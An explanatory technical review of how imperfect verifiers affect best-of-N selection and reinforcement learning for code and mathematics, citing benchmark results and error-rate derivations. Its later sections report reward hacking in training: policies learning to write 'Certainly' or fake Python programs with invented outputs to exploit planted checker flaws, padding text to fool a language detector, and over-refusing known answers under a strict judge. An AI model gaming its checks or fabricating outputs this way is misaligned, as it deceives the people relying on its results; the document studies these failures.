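Anthropic has tested how many bugs its models find in whole projects, a broader task than reviewing one pull request. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports results on 21 known *logic bugs* in SQLite and three other programs. In a logic bug, the software breaks a rule that its developers meant it to follow. An agent using Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs, and it found 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code broke. So much of the difficulty is working out what the code is supposed to do, and vague requests cause the same problem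 when a model reviews a patch.

Newer models did much better without the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, because recent models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing the code. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the 12 bugs that at least one model recognised and five of the nine that no model recognised. Opus 4.5 found one of those nine and Sonnet 4.5 found none, so the ability to find unfamiliar bugs has also improved.

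The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs, and a bug counted as found if any of them triggered it. Wrong guesses were not penalized, so the result does not measure how many false reports a developer would have to read. The same runs also found 316 other bugs in old versions of the projects. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of these, so at least about 60% were real. But a model judge had filtered the reports first, so this percentage does not apply to the reviewer's unfiltered output.

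The rubric experiment gives a rough idea of how often a model's objections are wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5, which could see the reference patch and the tests, judged 54% of the failed criteria useful, for example because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. Models produced both the objections and the assessment, and developers did not receive the criteria as review comments, so deployed reviewers may do better or worse.

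OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro allows a comparison with human reviewers, though the agents were reviewing benchmark tasks, not patches. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. The agents could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. They marked 200 tasks as broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, marked 249. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. To notice it, a reviewer has to think of a wrong patch that would pass the tests.

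## How much does an imperfect checker help in choosing among many attempts?

A model that fails a task once may solve it on another try, because it samples its answers, writing a different program each time. A developer can keep asking until a program passes some check, which is called *resampling*. Or the developer can request a fixed number of programs, N, and keep the one the verifier scores highest, which is called *best-of-N*.

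In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that an open model solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The result raised hopes for this approach, but the study used the benchmark's own tests both to choose a patch and to grade it, so a wrong patch that passed them counted as right.

### Why more attempts stop helping

Suppose a model solves a particular task with probability s on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. The verifier accepts a correct program with probability s·TPR, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − s)·FPR, and otherwise rejects. After a rejection, the next attempt has the same three probabilities, so it makes no difference how many attempts came before. Whenever the process stops, the chance that the accepted program is right is

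$$\frac{s\cdot\text{TPR}}{s\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-s)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

This is the precision formula again, applied to a single task. If a is the denominator, the chance that any one attempt is accepted, then the chance of having a correct answer after at most N attempts is

$$\frac{s\cdot\text{TPR}}{a}\,\bigl(1-(1-a)^N\bigr)$$

As N grows, the factor in brackets approaches 1 and the fraction in front stays the same, so that fraction is the upper limit on the developer's chance of getting a right answer. More attempts make the developer more likely to get an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the same formula holds if the developer makes all N attempts first and then picks one of the accepted programs at random.

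Take the verifier from the first section, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. On an easy task with s = 0.8, the ceiling is 0.72/0.76, or 95%. On a hard task with s = 0.05, it is 0.045/0.235, or 19%. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 tasks of each kind, with rounded numbers:

| Attempts allowed | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Hard, right | Hard, wrong | No answer | Share of answers that are right |
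|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 40 | 45 | 190 | 1,005 | 77% |
| 2 | 893 | 50 | 79 | 335 | 643 | 72% |
| 5 | 947 | 53 | 141 | 597 | 263 | 63% |
| 20 | 947 | 53 | 191 | 805 | 5 | 57% |
| Unlimited | 947 | 53 | 191 | 809 | 0 | 57% |

Unlimited retries double the number of tasks with an answer, but 631 of the 1,005 extra answers are wrong, nearly all of them on hard tasks. Retrying with the imperfect verifier still gives 1,139 correct programs, compared with 850 from a single unchecked attempt at each task. Retrying with a perfect verifier would eventually give 2,000.

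### When wrong answers carry a cost

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument for code. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier, and the much larger extended test suites to decide which programs were correct. Most models generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

Models that were less accurate on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. Several models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited retries, because their programs that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

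Stroebl and colleagues describe weaker models as producing more false positives, meaning that a larger share of their accepted programs are wrong. But the FPR, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, is lower for weaker models. Using Stroebl and colleagues' data, Iyengar found that HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With these FPRs, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

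Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for no answer, and subtracted a penalty for an accepted wrong answer, ignoring the cost of computing. The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. But for the Code Llama and Command families, the best number was much higher when the penalty was low, and the researchers could not explain why.

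The table above shows the same pattern. With a penalty of 1, the best limit is two attempts per task. With a penalty of 2 it is one, and with a penalty of 4 it is best not to try at all. This is because each rejection makes it less likely that the task is easy. The chance is 50% before the first attempt, 24% after one rejection and 9% after two, so later attempts go mostly to tasks on which an accepted program is probably wrong.

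### Where the false positives fall

The derivation assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that the developer treats all accepted programs alike. It allows the verifier's error rates to vary between tasks, but the worked example assumes they are the same for every task, and this makes a large difference.

Suppose instead that the tests for one hard task in five accept every wrong program and the tests for the other four accept none. The average FPR is still 0.2. With unlimited attempts, the accepted program is always right on the four tasks with good tests and right about 5% of the time on the other, so the average ceiling on hard tasks is 81% instead of 19%. On a task with good tests, only 4.5% of attempts produce a correct program that passes, so a 90% chance of getting an answer requires about 50 attempts.

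Real test suites lie between these two cases. Stroebl and colleagues found that tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, but these tasks were common. Fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks. For CodeContests, a set of contest problems, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks and a large share of them on a few. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports much higher rates on the same benchmark with randomly selected tests. Ten tests accepted 51% of the wrong programs written by a 3-billion-parameter model, and a single test accepted 80%.

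If false positives are rare or concentrated on a few tasks, a moderate number of retries can work well. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, compared eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one attempt by its 32-billion-parameter relative. Visible tests chose among the eight, and held-out tests graded the result:

| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
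|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The smaller model also finished sooner and used less energy. This is consistent with the ceiling, which only prevents a model from catching up with one whose first attempt is already above it. These two models are fairly close in ability. The system also always submits an answer, even when no program passes, and the scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers.

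The visible tests came from the benchmarks, and a developer with a new problem may have none. When a compressed version of the 7B model wrote its own tests, choosing among 50 attempts raised its score on BigCodeBench from 46.3% to 53.5%, compared with 67.9% with the benchmark's visible tests. Many correct and incorrect BigCodeBench programs gave identical results on every test the model had written, so no method of counting passes could have separated them. On LiveCodeBench, even 500 attempts produced no correct program for 57% of the tasks, and a better verifier cannot help with those.

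### Choosing by score

A verifier that gives graded scores is not bound by the same ceiling. As N grows, the highest score in the pool rises, so accuracy at large N depends on what share of the very highest-scoring programs are correct. Suppose a judge gives top marks to 20% of correct programs and 0.1% of wrong ones. On a hard task with s = 0.05, a program with top marks is then correct 91% of the time. If the judge instead gives top marks to 2% of wrong programs, a program with top marks is correct only 34% of the time. A few wrong programs with top marks can therefore make the selection much less accurate, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

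Iyengar tested both approaches on patches for SWE-bench Verified, using a model that estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one patch per problem, submitting it only if it scored at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was no other patch to submit. A strict threshold made more sense with four or more patches. With two or more, picking the patch with the highest score did better than any of the fixed thresholds.

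How long the success rate keeps rising with more attempts depends on the verifier. In *SWE-World* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter verifier that predicts the report a test run would produce raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% with one patch to 68.2% when choosing among eight. Two earlier verifiers reached only about 59% on the same patches, and one stopped improving after about five patches.

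### Turning a judge into a finer score

A model judge often gives two programs the same mark, which doesn't help in choosing between them. In July 2026, Kwok and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no extra training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible mark before writing one, and normally only the mark it writes is used. Their method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, instead averages all the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. If one program has a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another has a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, an ordinary judge would most likely give both a 5. The weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second program ranks higher.

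The method uses 20 levels, asks about several criteria separately and repeats each evaluation. Each evaluation gives an average mark

$$m = 1\cdot P(1) + 2\cdot P(2) + \cdots + 20\cdot P(20)$$

where P(g) is the judge's probability for mark g. With C criteria and K repetitions there are C × K of these averages, and the attempt's score is their mean. For coding, the three criteria are whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether the logs show signs of failure.

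In one example, two agents had each tried to speed up a database query, and only one had done so correctly. In 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, an ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, which would give 56% accuracy if coin flips broke the ties. Averaging over the probabilities of the same five levels ranked the attempts correctly 69 times and incorrectly 31 times. With 20 levels, the averaged score was right 77 times. The probabilities therefore contained information that the written mark discarded, but a score without ties can still be wrong.

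The method chooses among attempts by comparing them in pairs. It first arranges them in a ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Each attempt appears once first and once second, which offsets the judge's bias toward one position. The method then compares the remaining attempts only with the leaders, which saves many comparisons when the pool is large.

For SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues took one patch per problem from each of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

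| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average of the three models | 76.1% |
| Always Claude Opus 4.5, the best single model | 76.8% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 78.2% |
| Perfect selection | 84.4% |

Perfect selection, as defined by the benchmark's own, partly faulty tests, would have gained 8.3 points over the average. The method gained 2.1 points, about a quarter of that. It beat using Claude Opus 4.5 every time by 1.4 points, or seven problems out of 500, but required two more attempts per problem and the judging. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks at a command line, choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, which is 38% of the possible gain.

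The rubrics that Raghavendra and colleagues tested captured more of the possible gain, 56% for one model and 62% for the other. But those models were much weaker and made 16 attempts at each problem, so there were more failures to avoid, and the failures were probably more obvious.

Repeating an evaluation removes only the part of a judge's error that varies from one run to the next. Kwok and colleagues found that going from one repetition to 16 raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first few repetitions. Using different judges is similarly limited if they make the same mistakes. Iyengar shows that a majority vote raises the ceiling only if it increases the TPR by a larger factor than the FPR. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and a majority vote over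 nine verdicts was no better than a single verdict. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges agreed less on wrong answers, the same vote raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

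## What do random checker errors do to a model in training?

When a developer uses a verifier to choose one program, a single wrong verdict can ruin the result. A single wrong verdict matters less in training, because the policy learns from thousands of groups of rollouts and some errors cancel out. Errors cancel best when they are *random*, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the program is correct. A verifier with random errors accepts every wrong program with the same probability, whatever its bug or style.

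Real verifiers seldom make purely random errors. But researchers can inject random errors at a chosen rate, and the mathematics is simple enough that they can predict the effect on training.

### Why learning can survive

Rad and colleagues make the strongest case that random errors do no lasting harm. They consider one task and two kinds of answer, correct and wrong. Let p be the probability that the policy's answer is wrong, and let z be the policy's internal score for wrong answers relative to correct ones, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The argument has four steps:

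1. The verifier accepts a rollout with probability q = TPR·(1 − p) + FPR·p. Rewards are 1 or 0, so their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
2. In a large group, the advantage of a correct answer averages (TPR − q)/σ and that of a wrong answer averages (FPR − q)/σ. The gap between them is (TPR − FPR)/σ, which is J/σ.
3. A wrong rollout with advantage A changes z in proportion to A(1 − p), and a correct one changes it in proportion to −A·p. Averaged over all rollouts, the change in z is −η·p(1 − p)·J/σ, where η is the step size.
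4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

The share of wrong answers therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The step size, σ and the squared terms are all positive, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of J. If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is 0, their share doesn't change systematically, and if J is below 0, they become more common until they replace the correct answers.

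The other factors affect how fast the policy learns. The factor p²(1 − p)² is largest when half the answers are wrong. It is zero if the policy always or never succeeds, because GRPO then has no mix of right and wrong answers to compare. A policy that never produces a correct answer to a task can't learn it this way, even from a perfect verifier. Dividing by σ makes learning slower for the same J when the rewards vary more.

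The verifier from the first section has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. If the policy is right 10% of the time, this verifier accepts 27% of rollouts, so σ is 0.44. Correct answers then have an average advantage of 1.42 and wrong ones −0.16, a gap of 1.58. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 3.33, so learning starts at 47% of full speed. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. Here J is 0.7, but training still needs about twice as many steps at first because the many accepted wrong answers also raise σ.

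If J is positive, however, wrong answers eventually disappear whatever the error rates, which affect only how fast this happens. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". They extend the argument to tasks with several correct and several wrong approaches, where whether the model gets better or worse still depends only on J. The correct approach that was most probable at the start tends to crowd out the other correct ones, so the model's answers become less varied as they become more accurate.

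### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked each program, and the researchers flipped the verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. Training lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems, with eight rollouts per group. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

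The table gives averages over five runs. The last column is the predicted initial learning speed, using the derivation above adapted to groups of eight and assuming every problem starts with the same 12.8% chance of success.

| FPR | False negative rate | J | Final accuracy | Gain, relative to clean training | Predicted starting speed, relative to clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
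| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% | 61% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% | 33% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −158% | −8% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, barely changed when J was 0 and collapsed when J was negative. When J was positive, it also improved at close to the predicted speeds.

In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, so J alone does not determine the speed. The speed at the start of training explains this better than the speed at the end. When most programs are wrong, a high FPR fills the groups with undeserved rewards, while a high false negative rate mostly leaves groups with no reward at all, and the model learns nothing from those. Rad and colleagues relate the difference to the end of training, when the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion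 to 1/t with false negatives and 1/t² without them, where t is training time. But that would make false negatives the more harmful error.

The model collapsed much faster than the equation predicts. At a J of −0.1, it should move at about a twelfth of the clean speed. Rad and colleagues suggest that their training software contributed. The software gives no reward to answers over the length limit, so J would have fallen further if the failing model wrote longer answers.

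The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning remains untested. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, and at that point a run that is only slower looks the same as one that will level off at a lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and take no position on what the final accuracy would have been. The distinction matters less when the computing budget is fixed, because slower learning then also means a worse model.

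### Flipping whole groups or single programs

The derivation assumes that errors are independent, but they can also occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several ways of grouping the same number of errors. They trained the reasoning models Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 exercises from MBPP and tested them on another 90. Each exercise has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. The model being trained writes 16 programs per exercise, which produces a grid of 48 test results.

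The researchers flipped results with a probability of 10% in four ways, drawing new errors each time an exercise came up. The scores are the average share of tests passed at the end of training, measured without noise:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All results for all 16 programs | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 88.1% | 86.9% |
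| All three results for one program | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| A single result | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Flipping whole groups did no visible harm, while flipping programs separately lowered Qwen3's score by about 2 points and GLM4's by about 5. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Plesner and colleagues explored whole-group flips in more detail, with three to six runs of Qwen3 at each rate. These scores average two evaluations late in training:

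| Groups flipped | Score | Difference from clean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | | |
| 10% | 88.4% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The measured loss stays within 1 point at error rates up to 20% and reaches 2 points at 30%. But the intervals extend to losses of about 3 and 4 points, and they cover only variation between training runs on the same 90 exercises, so a different set of exercises could give different results.

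A small group shows why whole-group flips are so mild. Take the group of four from the first section in which the only correct program has an advantage of +1.73. Flipping every reward turns 1, 0, 0 and 0 into 0, 1, 1 and 1, so every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. If A is the list of correct advantages and p now stands for the probability of a flip, the average is

$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

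At a flip rate of 20%, the correct program still has an average advantage of 0.6 × 1.73, or 1.04. The average update keeps its direction as long as p is below one half. (Training need not slow down in proportion. Plesner and colleagues point out that Adam, the optimiser they used, rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients.)

Flipping each program's reward separately can change how the programs rank. In the same group, one flip can make a wrong program tie with the correct one or leave the model nothing to learn from, as the first section showed. If the rewards of the correct program and a wrong one both flip, the wrong program ranks above the correct one.

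At a 20% flip rate, though, the correct program's advantage, averaged over every possible combination of flips, is still 0.99, almost the same as with whole-group flips. So the average update does not explain why separate flips do more harm. A more likely reason is that they add noise to many more groups. With 16 programs per group and a 10% flip rate, whole-group flips leave 90% of groups untouched, while separate flips leave only 19%.

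The difference is greatest when all 16 programs are correct, which happens more often as the policy improves. Flipping the whole group's rewards makes them all 0, so they are still equal and the policy doesn't change. If only one program's reward flips, that program gets an advantage of −3.9 despite being correct.

A verifier that judges each program separately would normally make errors of this second kind. It would reverse a whole group only if it rejected every correct program in the group and accepted every wrong one. The small losses at 20% and 30% therefore do not show that an ordinary verifier with those error rates would do as little harm in training.

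The researchers also left part of the learning signal in this experiment uncorrupted. A response without a properly marked block of code always received a penalty of −0.25. Qwen3 scored 48.7% before training, and many early responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. Some of the improvement to 89% may come from learning to finish in time, which Plesner and colleagues can't separate from better programming.

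They also tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but the design can't show which error is worse. A false positive event made every test result in the group a pass and a false negative event made every result a failure, so in both cases all the rewards were equal and the policy learned nothing about correctness.

There is some evidence of similar tolerance outside programming. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on multiple-choice science questions. Its best score was 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with rewards flipped for 30% of groups, though each setting had only one run. Gupta and Joshi report a larger test by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, compared with 76% in clean training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions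 had reversed rewards, even though J was still 0.4, so a positive J evidently does not guarantee success for every model.

### Larger losses in mathematics

In other experiments, checker errors did much more harm. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, flipped verdicts on individual answers to mathematics problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH benchmark. At a J of 0.7, the false positive rate was 10% and the false negative rate was 20%. At a J of 0.3, the rates were 30% and 40%.

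| Model | Benchmark | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

With a J of 0.1, Llama-3.2-1B's score on GSM8K fell by almost 31 points, but Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing on MATH. One possible reason is that noisy rewards do little harm to a model that gains little from clean ones.

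In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters using the milder pair of error rates. Across six mathematics benchmarks, noisy training did worse than clean training unless the researchers corrected the update for the known error rates. Uncorrected noise can also hurt performance outside the trained task. Gupta and Joshi report that in this study it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%.

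Different training settings may explain part of the conflict with the more optimistic results. Both of these studies used a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues switched it off. With this penalty, training settles where the rewards and the penalty balance. Random errors weaken the rewards but not the penalty, so training settles closer to the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final accuracy is then strictly lower than with clean rewards, however long training lasts. The theory of Rad and colleagues gives the same result once it includes the penalty, so "rate, not fate" holds only without the penalty.

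The size of this effect depends on the strength of the penalty, β. Suppose a policy starts at 10% correct and learns from a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. With β = 0.5, El Mansouri and colleagues' equation for GRPO gives a final accuracy of 69%, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect verifier. With β = 0.1, both verifiers lead to an accuracy close to 100%. In this idealised model, verifier errors under a weak penalty would therefore not explain losses of 10 points or more.

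Several other settings probably matter. Training in the experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues had a fixed length, so slower learning shows up as lower accuracy. Most of their runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. Their update also leaves out clipping, which limits how much an update can gain from changing an answer's probability. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that clipping makes training steadier but does not remove the bias from wrong verdicts.

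None of these settings explains why Qwen3-4B lost 27 points at a J of 0.3 while Llama-3.2-3B lost almost none under the same procedure. The two models differ in both size and family, so there is no simple rule for predicting how much noise a new model will tolerate.

### When random rewards seem to work

If the verifier's verdicts are coin tosses, J is 0 and the theory predicts no systematic learning. Rad and colleagues observed roughly this. Plesner and colleagues got a much less stable result when they flipped half of all groups. Their four runs differed enormously and averaged 36% late in training, below the untrained model's 49%.

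In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi, who summarise the debate that followed, note that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping caused the gains from random rewards. Clipping limits updates in a way that may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to account for the gains. It proposes instead that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

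Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest from memory for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily, but random rewards produced small, unstable gains at most. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

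Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found gains on newly generated problems. It compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general training and one from shortly afterwards, when training on more specialised material had begun. Both were trained on the same answers, written by one version or the other, with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each source of answers. When trained on the later version's answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version 13.7. When trained on the earlier version's answers, they gained 0.6 and 4.5 points on average.

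In the best run, the later version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80%. Mao and colleagues think that the later model already had much of the necessary skill but did not use it reliably, and that chance rewards sometimes reinforced behaviour that made it use that skill. The researchers also tried replacing the problems with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in one run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

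The average gains are much smaller than the best ones, and they may come partly from the model's low starting score. Random updates move the model in no particular direction, but a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points and has far more room to gain. The theory covers only the average change in the probability of the answers being trained on, so it does not rule out side effects on how the model approaches other problems.

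A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing each result with a run on random rewards and another that rewards only the format. They recommend making these comparisons on more than one model family, with problems published after the models' training data was collected.

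## When does a faulty checker make a reasoning model worse?

Random errors mostly weaken the learning signal, and longer training can often make up for that. But a real verifier's errors have patterns, and the pessimistic case is that training amplifies them. A model judge that misses a certain kind of bug tends to miss it every time. The policy then gets full reward for programs with that bug, which may be easier to write than correct ones, and each reward makes them more common. As the policy changes, the verifier's false positive rate can rise from almost zero to almost 100%, while anyone watching only the reward sees steady progress. If this is right, measuring a verifier's accuracy before training offers little protection, and longer training makes the problem worse.

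A *systematic error* depends on some property of the task or the answer, so it recurs. It is also an *exploitable error* if it leads the judge to accept wrong answers of a kind that the policy can learn to produce. In the meeting-room task, a judge that never checks for one booking lying inside another will accept every program that gets only this case wrong. A policy that already writes such programs can easily write more of them, so the error is exploitable. If a judge wrongly accepted any program of exactly 1,731 characters, the error would also be systematic, but it would be hard to exploit because a policy would rarely write a program of that length.

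A model can end up "worse" in three senses, and the evidence for them differs:

- *Below clean training*: the model is less accurate than it would have been with the clean reward, which comes from the best available reference check. It may still have improved a great deal.
- *Below its own peak*: accuracy rose and then fell, so stopping earlier would have given a better model.
- *Below the untrained model*: the training did more harm than good.

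### Planting errors in an exact checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors one at a time in an otherwise exact checker. They used arithmetic instead of code, because a computer can grade every answer exactly. A typical problem is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using new problems at every step so that neither model could memorise answers. Each trained model then answered 500 further problems 16 times. The table shows the share of answers that were correct:

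| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean training) | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
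| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Untrained model | 20.6% or 53.3% | 16.2% or 28.3% |

The untrained models have two scores because accuracy depends on the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of each answer. The lower score comes from the temperature used in training.

Rejections that followed a pattern did little harm to Qwen. When the checker rejected answers with the formatting mark, the model first stopped using the mark and then learned arithmetic as usual. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every correct answer in English, so almost nothing earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language-detection software misidentify the language. Both models then improved, but later than usual.

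OLMo lost more in some of these runs, ending 9 points below clean training when the checker rejected correct answers that lacked the mark, and more than 13 points below when it rejected half of the correct answers at random. Egashira and colleagues class both as delays, but if a delay outlasts the training budget, the model still ends up less accurate. They also point out that the policy can't learn from its correct answers in a subject where the checker rejects all of them.

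Patterned rejections can do more lasting harm if the policy can avoid them by not answering. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which always earned half a point. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave in training about the capitals of former states. After 120 steps, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, although none of these questions had come up in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it still knew most of them. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, the policy could avoid a wrongful rejection only by giving a correct answer in another form.

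Patterned acceptances did far more damage in the arithmetic experiment. With "Certainly", both models *plateaued*, meaning they improved but stopped improving too early. Qwen ended 21 points below clean training and OLMo 39 points below, but both remained above the untrained models. With "python", both models *collapsed* and ended far below the untrained models.

Policies rewarded for "Certainly" began with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a Python program, which they could not run, and then made up its output. For the problem above, where the answer is 79.637, one such response gave −33.054.

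The plateau affected how reliably Qwen solved problems more than which problems it could solve. The "Certainly" model solved 90% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 91% after clean training. OLMo's gap was wider, at 83% compared with 96%.

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

An answer containing the planted word always gets a reward of 1, while an ordinary answer gets it only if it is correct. As long as the policy makes mistakes, answers with the word therefore get a higher average reward, so the policy learns to write more of them. Once every answer contains the word, all rewards are equal and learning stops. The policy's accuracy then depends on how often answers containing the word are correct.

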